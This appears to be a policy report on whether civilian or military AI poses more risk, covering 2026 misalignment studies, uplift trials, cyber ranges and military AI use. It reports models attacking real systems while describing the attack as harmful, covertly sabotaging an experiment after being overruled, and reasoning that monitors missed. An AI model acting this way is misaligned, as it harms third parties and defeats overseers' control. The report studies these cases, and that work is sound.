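Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence would have stopped the attack. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. Some edits stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits in place, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person.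 When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where their own answers described the attack as harmful. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning mentioned more often that it might be under test, which may explain part of the improvement.

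Other companies' models misbehave too, at least in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested twelve models from six developers in the role of a research assistant at an AI company, whose managers had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly altered or blocked it in another eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one covert change, and the other ten models made none in a combined 200 runs. Open but unauthorised interference was much more common. Ten of the twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

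These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one against a few specific models. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its reasoning also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. The results do show that open or covert defiance of instructions is not limited to models trained by one company, and the scenario did not involve armed forces.

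Independent review has lagged behind the companies' own. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI arranged for METR to review its incident as well. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The most thorough outside work so far is therefore UK AISI's, and the institute was investigating a test it had designed itself.

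### The same model in a military setting

Errors may do more harm if a defence ministry deploys a model with these tendencies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* describes a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, which could start a wider conflict. Armies must also expect capable enemies to feed their systems false information. Mythos 5 drew the wrong conclusion from evidence that nobody had falsified, so deliberate deception would presumably make such errors more likely.

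The risk also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Neither point offers much reassurance about a military cyber unit, which attacks networks as part of its job and would probably want those safeguards off. Some civilian users are in nearly the same position, since Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. The task and the safeguards seem to predict this danger better than whether the user is civilian or military.

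Secrecy would make failures harder to find. UK AISI's researchers could read the models' full reasoning and re-run the incident, which outsiders could not do on a classified network. A ministry's own monitoring might not be enough either. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Armed forces have particular reason to worry about this because so much of their work consists of realistic exercises.

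Military organisation also offers some protection. Armed forces have formal procedures for approving weapons and a chain of command that determines who may authorise an attack and on which targets. The incidents suggest that clear authority would help a good deal. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to target. When Anthropic's researchers added signs that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The explicit prohibition in UK AISI's experiment cut Mythos 5's attacks from 100 to 12 per cent of samples. The rate might have fallen further had the prohibition been in the model's main instructions, but 12 per cent is still far too high for anything connected to a weapon.

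Approval procedures have a different weakness. In 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI, and described existing certification as based on conventional systems. A missile that passes its trials should behave much the same afterwards. An AI weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, and repeatedly tuning it for the European trials can make its performance elsewhere worse. Strict procedures would catch this only if they included tests in the other environments where the weapon might be used.

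### Where the hazard starts and where it does most damage

National security analysts often treat risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this formula to AI. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that allow the harm to happen, and consequence is the harm that results.

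If a bank and a defence ministry use the same misaligned model, the threat, meaning the model's tendency to misbehave, is the same for both. If the ministry's discipline made it half as vulnerable but its errors were a hundred times as harmful, its risk would be fifty times the bank's. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they illustrate how military use can be far more dangerous even when the hazard comes from a civilian company. Better training that halved the model's tendency to misbehave would halve the risk for both customers.

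The evidence indicates that misalignment originates in training, through a mechanism that does not require a military developer or user. All the documented cases above involve commercial models, but this partly reflects who publishes, since little is known about models that armed forces may have trained in secret.

The causes of unreliability are more divided between developer and deployer. A model's poor performance in unfamiliar conditions begins with its training data, but the organisation that deploys it chooses the conditions. Accidents of interaction begin almost entirely with that organisation, whether it is a bank or an army. The premise that these dangers can come from either the civilian or the military side therefore holds for all of them, but the remedies differ. Duties on developers would reduce misalignment for everyone, while preventing accidents also requires duties on each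 user, including armed forces.

It is less certain where the damage would be worst. A single mistake would clearly do the most damage in a weapon or command system, but loss of control may do the most damage on the developer's own premises. UK AISI warns of harm from capable agents that exceed their authority in internal research.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take that possibility. The Federation of American Scientists describes one camp that considers AI overhyped, another that expects a powerful but manageable technology whose main dangers include brittle deployment and excessive trust, and a third that fears systems people can no longer control. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to the third camp's concern about control, but they were far from catastrophic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records Anthropic's view that the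 sabotage risk from its models of that time was "very low but not negligible", though those models were much less capable than the ones in the 2026 incidents. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn expects more such behaviour and told Scientific American that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it".

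## Biological and cyber attacks with commercial models

Critics of the civil-military line also argue that a commercial model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Researchers have tested this mostly in biology and computer security. By December 2026, a commercial model with its safeguards switched off could break into a hardened simulated company network without human help. The evidence in biology is weaker. A large laboratory trial of models from mid-2025 found at most a modest benefit for beginners.

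### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what they could do with other available tools. Researchers can measure it with a randomised trial in which two groups attempt the same task. The control group has ordinary tools, such as search engines and online videos, and the other group has the same tools plus the model. The difference between their results is the uplift. The control group is necessary because a model may only repeat what the user could have found in a textbook.

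Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as one stage of an attack. This task may be easier than the real stage, since the study provides an equipped laboratory and legal supplies, and the participants do not need to hide their work. It may also be harder, since the participants usually have to work alone and stop on a fixed date.

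A result for one stage is also a poor guide to a whole attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack had five independent stages and a beginner had a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The beginner would have about a 3 per cent chance of completing all five. If a model raised the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, the overall chance would more than double, to about 8 per cent. But if the chance at one stage were still near zero, the overall chance would be too, however much the model helped with the others. People can therefore look at the same modest result and disagree about the danger.

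Computer-based studies are cheaper than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of questions and exercises. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical training did longer tasks that required programming, typically one each. A study like this can test planning and analysis, but not the ability to work with living cells.

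Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which frontier models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. But a model's high score doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask it, or could carry out its instructions by hand.

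### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues tested this. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as the stand-in. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks.

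The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using models, but no laboratory protocols.

Four people in the model group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

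The other results suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

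The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. Both the people using models and those without them rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people using models became less confident in them, while those without models became more confident that a model would have helped.

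People who think the biological risk is overstated can cite the trial's main result, but the partial progress and the age of the models give others reason to worry. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials, so that obstacle has probably shrunk since 2025. Better chatbots are less likely to improve a beginner's manual skill. The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026. It supports the UN Panel's view that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

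Besides chatbots, some open-weight models built for working with proteins also matter in biology. Their developers can try to make them safer by removing dangerous data before training. AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this filtering is effective and selective, but that its effects may not survive fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, whether they are civilian or military.

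### Breaking into a simulated company network

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and much clearer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by planning an attack, linking many steps and recovering when something fails. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find.

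Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has no planted route. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the institute announced that both of those OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

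| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

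Several test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, so the test didn't show whether the models could avoid detection or stay in a network after someone noticed them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had planned. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

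The effect of the other conditions is harder to judge. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The institute describes the results as a minimum for what the models can do, since passing one range doesn't show their upper limit.

A range test measures what a model can do alone. It has no control group, so it does not measure uplift, and the institute did not run human attackers through the same network for comparison. Humans spent five months building the network, not attacking it, so when some news coverage compared that time with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, the comparison did not show how much faster the model is than human attackers. Still, if a model can carry out the whole attack, a beginner needs little more than a goal and a version of the model that won't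 refuse. The uplift for that person could be far larger than any in the biology trial.

Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results don't show what GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two Astra models, could do. They do suggest that some real targets were still too hard for a model that solved Zero Energy every time.

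OpenAI didn't need a military customer to produce this ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute believes attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A company that only wanted to sell a better programming assistant could therefore produce a model that is also better at cyber attacks.

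### How an attacker could get the ability

The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards. OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to approved security users and monitors their activity. An attacker could try to trick the public version into helping, which is known as jailbreaking. In February 2026, the institute described an automated technique that finds jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

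An attacker could also wait for an open-weight model with similar abilities, since users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. In tests published in mid-2026, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But the institute warned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that began with Mythos Preview, so the wait could be longer.

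Attackers already use weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software designed for testing a network's defences with cheap open-weight models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. So far, the observed benefits to attackers are mostly greater speed, larger scale and lower cost.

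### One ability for attack and defence

Defenders need to find software flaws just as attackers do, because they can't fix a flaw until someone finds it. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates in 2026, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. NCSC chief Richard Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of the newly found flaws. This fits the NCSC's later warning, which described attackers exploiting old weaknesses.

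Attack and defence may not stay balanced. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. A plausible reason defenders are more constrained is that a hospital, for example, must check that its equipment will still work before it lets an AI agent change its live network, while a criminal can skip such checks.

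This makes a general ban on the ability unattractive. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, urges wider use of AI for defence, though the Forum is an industry body whose members have models to sell. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening AI for defenders. OpenAI's scheme for approved security users roughly follows this approach by vetting people who want fewer restrictions.

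A civil-military line would sort the same users badly. It would group a criminal gang with the hospital it attacks, and a military unit that attacks networks with one that protects them. Whether a user has permission to test a network is much more relevant to the danger, and both civilian and military users may have or lack that permission. Someone who buys access from an illegal reseller is also unlikely to be truthful about their occupation.

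The civilian-military boundary causes fewer problems where the law regulates the model before anyone uses it, as the EU AI Act does. It has more effect at the UN, where the Panel could discuss a result like Zero Energy in connection with criminals but probably not with armed forces.

### SIPRI's account of civilian AI

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces this gap to separate diplomatic tracks. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons, while diplomats discussing autonomous weapons and military AI concentrated on systems developed for armed forces.

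Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways in which civilian AI can endanger international security. People can misuse it, it can cause accidents, and its spread can change the balance of power within and between states. They argue that AI lowers the skill needed for misuse, lets attackers work on a larger scale and may create new ways to do harm. Many other civilian products can also be misused, and they cite ISIS's use of Toyota pick-up trucks. They see AI as different because one general-purpose product can help with a wider range of harmful tasks.

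The study's examples involve both civilians and soldiers. Cybercriminals used Anthropic's Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. Armed forces and other groups have flown DJI drones in many wars, including the one in Ukraine, although the company says it opposes turning its products into weapons. These cases are good evidence that harm can start with a civilian product, but weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since none came close to mass death and the study maps possible dangers without measuring how likely they are.

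Their definition of misuse is also limited to uses that a technology's creators did not intend and would consider harmful. If a company knowingly sells a model to a state's cyber unit for attacking foreign networks, the attack isn't misuse in this sense, however much damage it does. The definition therefore covers attacks by criminals, and by armies that ignore a company's wishes, better than attacks by armies that are its customers.

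Boulanin and colleagues recommend that developers look for such risks during research and design, but they do not think voluntary effort is enough. Small and medium-sized companies told them that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. The researchers call on governments to set minimum standards together. Such standards would apply to a developer whether or not it had a military customer.

### Whether states remain the most capable attackers

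A defender of the civil-military line could reply that beginners and criminals are a distraction. States can pay specialists, run laboratories with trained staff, collect secret software flaws and spend years inside a foreign network. If only states can cause a catastrophe, agreements about their military programmes would deal with most of the danger, and civilian models would need much lighter rules.

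The first part of this reply is plausible. Zero Energy left out human defenders, whom well-funded state attackers have long experience avoiding. In biology, beginners struggled with work that a state's scientists already know how to do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their basic goals, which suggests that today's strongest attackers may stay ahead.

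But the conclusion about lighter rules doesn't follow. State attackers can use commercial models too, so stronger security and testing at the companies would also limit what some states can do. Many state attackers work for intelligence agencies or contractors, so a rule about armed forces could miss them. The gap between states and everyone else also matters less if the weaker attackers become dangerous enough. The median cost of a successful run was $168, so money would hardly limit who could attempt an attack like the one on Zero Energy, although the need to get a model without safeguards still would.

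The reply is harder to assess for biological weapons, because the trial with beginners didn't measure how much a model would help an experienced team. Such a team might gain less because it already knows the basics, or more because it could recognise and correct the model's mistakes. A trial with trained biologists would help to settle this.

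## What armed forces use AI for

Critics of the civil-military boundary also argue that "military" is a poor sign of danger because most military AI does routine office, supply and analysis work. The claim about routine work is very likely true of the United States if "most" is judged by number of users. It is less clear if judged by number of projects or contract value, and none of these counts measures danger.

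### Nine kinds of military use

Four of the table's eight examples come from the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group. The other four come from the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* and an article in The Decoder on Chinese military procurement.

| Use | Example | General-purpose model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
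| Administration | A military version of ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork | Yes | Air Force Personnel Center |
| Maintenance and supply | DART, US software that planned the movement of people and supplies in the 1990s | No | Belfer Center |
| Training | Military simulations that researchers at a Chinese university generated with a DeepSeek model | Yes | Belfer Center |
| Intelligence analysis | Palantir software that combined satellite images with classified intelligence for Ukraine | Unclear | Belfer Center |
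| Planning | The same military version of ChatGPT, for unclassified planning documents | Yes | Air Force Personnel Center |
| Cyber operations | Chinese tests of AI for cyber defence | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Targeting support | Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems | Unclear | Belfer Center |
| Weapons | Chinese tests of AI for uncrewed combat vehicles | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Nuclear command | No confirmed public example | – | – |

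Some of these examples are weak. The Chinese simulations were university research, not army training, and a test of an uncrewed vehicle doesn't show that anyone has fielded one. The clear uses of general-purpose models are all in paperwork and simulation, though this may partly reflect what governments are willing to describe.

### Office work on GenAI.mil

The best evidence that armed forces use AI mostly for routine work comes from GenAI.mil, which the US Department of War (also known as the Department of Defense) opened in December 2025. Service members, civilian staff and contractors can use its commercial models for back-office work and other tasks. Google's Gemini came first, and the department announced in August 2026 that it had added ChatGPT and Grok. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the service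 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). About half a million of them seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

Officials' figures don't match very well. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, which is higher than Mazol's total for the whole life of the service.

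The number of prompts is a rough check on how many people use the system regularly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 each in up to five months. Most of them seem to use it only occasionally, so Mazol's figure of half a million is the most believable estimate of regular users.

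Officials mostly describe using AI for paperwork. Michael said the service could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. The Department of War is also moving GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search tool, onto GenAI.mil. A separate pilot will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

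Civilian agencies use AI for much the same things. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lists 20 widely used applications, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and sorting email. Summarising a personnel policy with Gemini is about as dangerous in a defence ministry as in a health ministry.

However, these figures probably overstate how routine military AI is. Totals of users and prompts don't show what people asked for, and DefenseScoop found early users already applying GenAI.mil to tasks "down to the tactical level". The service also started on unclassified networks, while the most sensitive work is done on classified ones. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, and to special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. The share of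 routine work may be lower there, and outsiders are unlikely to see the figures.

### What official inventories leave out

A full list of military uses would be better evidence than a count of users. The US government publishes an inventory of AI uses, but the Office of Management and Budget exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from reporting, and tells other agencies to leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. Most research is also exempt. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice the previous year's total, of which the agencies classed 445 as high-impact.

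Even for civilian agencies, the number of entries is a poor measure of how much people use AI. An agency can report a common use once, no matter how many offices share it, so a drafting tool that every employee uses may count as one entry, the same as a single specialised system.

Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) describes an audit that found at least 685 Pentagon AI projects, ranging from uncrewed systems to target recognition. Most were still in research and development. Only 23 of the Army's roughly 232 projects had become procurement programmes, and the Navy funded about 39 of its 215 through procurement.

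The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the department's early inventory excluded classified activities. Officials said they would deal with those activities in later phases, and GAO eventually accepted their roadmap. By 2024 the department was keeping an internal inventory, according to its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024). But under the federal exemption it doesn't have to publish the list, so the public can't tell what share of US military AI is classified.

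The Belfer Center cites an estimate that military spending on AI worldwide doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028, but it doesn't break down these figures by use.

Contract ceilings set only the most that the Pentagon may spend, but they allow a rough comparison of two American systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling for Maven, a Palantir data platform that supports targeting, to more than $1 billion. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) connects GenAI.mil with contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Maven therefore had a higher ceiling than the four contracts combined, although it has about a seventeenth as many users as GenAI.mil. Which system is larger depends on whether one counts ceilings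 or users.

### Chinese procurement and allied use

The evidence on China concerns intelligence and combat much more than office work, partly because of what researchers looked for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of public requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It is good evidence that China wants AI for these purposes, but it can't show what proportion of Chinese military AI is used for routine tasks such as office work.

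A related study from the same institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards over the same two years. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, but only 338 won two or more. The researchers sorted these repeat winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors". A rule that applied only to traditional arms companies would miss many of these suppliers. CSET also reports that the Chinese military is using large language models trained on American-designed chips.

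Less information is available about American allies. NATO uses Maven for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to the Belfer Center, but that doesn't show how much of the alliance's AI use is for targeting and how much is for paperwork.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), the memorandum containing the order, sets up seven projects. Only two of them, GenAI.mil and a programme to build AI agents for administrative workflows, are for office work.

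Three projects are for warfighting. Swarm Forge will test new ways of fighting with and against AI, Ender's Foundry will improve simulations, and Agent Network will develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant, which concerns deterrence.

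Five of the seven projects therefore serve combat or intelligence, even though GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven. These are orders, so they don't show that any of the projects works. The public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but a classified annex covers other projects.

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, and told the department to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wants to remove testing and certification policies that slow deployment, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

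Thirty days is short compared with the time it took to explain the incidents earlier in 2026. Anthropic took from July to September to conclude that recklessness and biased reasoning had contributed to its models' attacks on real systems. A model with a similar flaw could therefore be in use throughout the US military before its developer understood the problem. A company that installs every new model immediately takes the same risk, though usually with less at stake.

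### AI in targeting

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in several recent wars, but the evidence often concerns systems that may have little in common with frontier models. In Ukraine, Palantir's MetaConstellation helped locate Russian troops for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson, according to the Belfer Center. Ukraine retook the city in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is good evidence that combining data from many sources is militarily useful, but it provides very little evidence about today's general-purpose models.

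Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems process satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes that they helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, but that how well they perform is unknown and hotly debated. The Belfer Center discusses both systems as products of the same technical advance that led to modern language models, but it doesn't show that either system uses a language model.

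Maven is a more complicated case because it has changed. It started in 2017 as a project that used narrow image-recognition models, trained to find and classify possible targets in battlefield data. By 2026, it had become a platform that combines many kinds of data and software.

Harper reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran. That averages about 340 a day. The figure shows that the US military relied on Maven on a large scale, but not how many targets the software proposed, how many strikes were mistaken, or whether a language model was involved.

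Sullivan writes that US forces reportedly used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, as they began the operation, less than a day after the Pentagon had labelled the company a national security risk over its usage restrictions. The opinion piece *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets through Palantir's software on classified networks.

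If that report is right, a general-purpose commercial model has already helped choose targets. But both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows how much Claude added to Maven's older software or how often people rejected its suggestions. They are reasonable evidence that a frontier model was involved in targeting, but not of how well it performed.

### Counting uses and weighing them

Military AI could pose significant risk even if nearly all of it were routine. Counting systems or users doesn't measure how likely each use is to cause harm or how bad that harm would be.

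Suppose an army has a thousand document summarisers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a death in a given year. Together they would contribute to about one death every ten years. If a single targeting system caused mistakes in 1 per cent of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, there would be 130 mistaken strikes in that time. The probabilities are invented, but the targeting system would still be much more dangerous even if its error rate were a hundred times lower.

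A targeting system can also increase harm without making mistakes. Sullivan points out that under the laws of war, expected civilian harm is weighed separately for each strike. Software that finds many more lawful targets may therefore lead to many more civilian deaths, even if every strike is legal.

"Analysis" is an especially misleading category. The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) describes Maven as a platform that analyses and combines sensor data to detect objects. An inventory could list it in the same category as a tool that looks for patterns in sick leave. But misidentifying people can be as deadly as an aiming error. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Summarising intercepted messages might also look like office work, but a commander could rely on the summary to approve a strike.

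Not everyone with access to a targeting platform chooses targets. Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and the Marine Corps widened access again in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). But Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so some of the new users may work mainly on tasks such as supplying spare parts. The product's name is therefore not a much better guide to danger than the word "military".

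Routine systems can be riskier than their tasks suggest. Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents with GenAI.mil by April 2026. An agent that only drafts reports can do limited damage, but one that can alter supply records or send orders on a secret network could do much more if it exceeded its authority, as commercial models did in the 2026 tests. Many agents may also rely on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect thousands of offices at once, a danger that adding up the risks of separate tools would miss.

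The critics are right that "military" is a poor sign of danger, because the label covers both a clerk's drafting tool and software that proposes bombing targets. Some of these military uses are among the most dangerous uses of AI. Regulators would learn more by asking what decisions a system's output feeds into and what the system can do without approval. Rules based on the answers would treat Maven's budgeting work and its targeting work differently, even though the same armed force runs both on the same platform.

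## Reasons to keep separate rules for military AI

Defenders of separate rules can accept that most military AI is routine, because their case depends on the uses that aren't and on the institutions that run them. An army, unlike a bank, can start a war by mistake. But the same reasons can support either additional rules for military uses or an exemption for military systems from general rules.

### War games with language models

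If two rival states both use AI to interpret warnings and propose responses, one system could mistake a defensive deployment for preparation to attack and recommend a counter-move, which the other system could mistake for aggression. Commanders who feel they must act within minutes may not find the error in time. There is no public record of such a spiral between real military systems, so the evidence comes from simulated crises in which language models play the governments.

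In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each run, one model played all eight countries, which chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, even to nuclear weapons. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one its developer had not trained on human feedback.

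In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so the models could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

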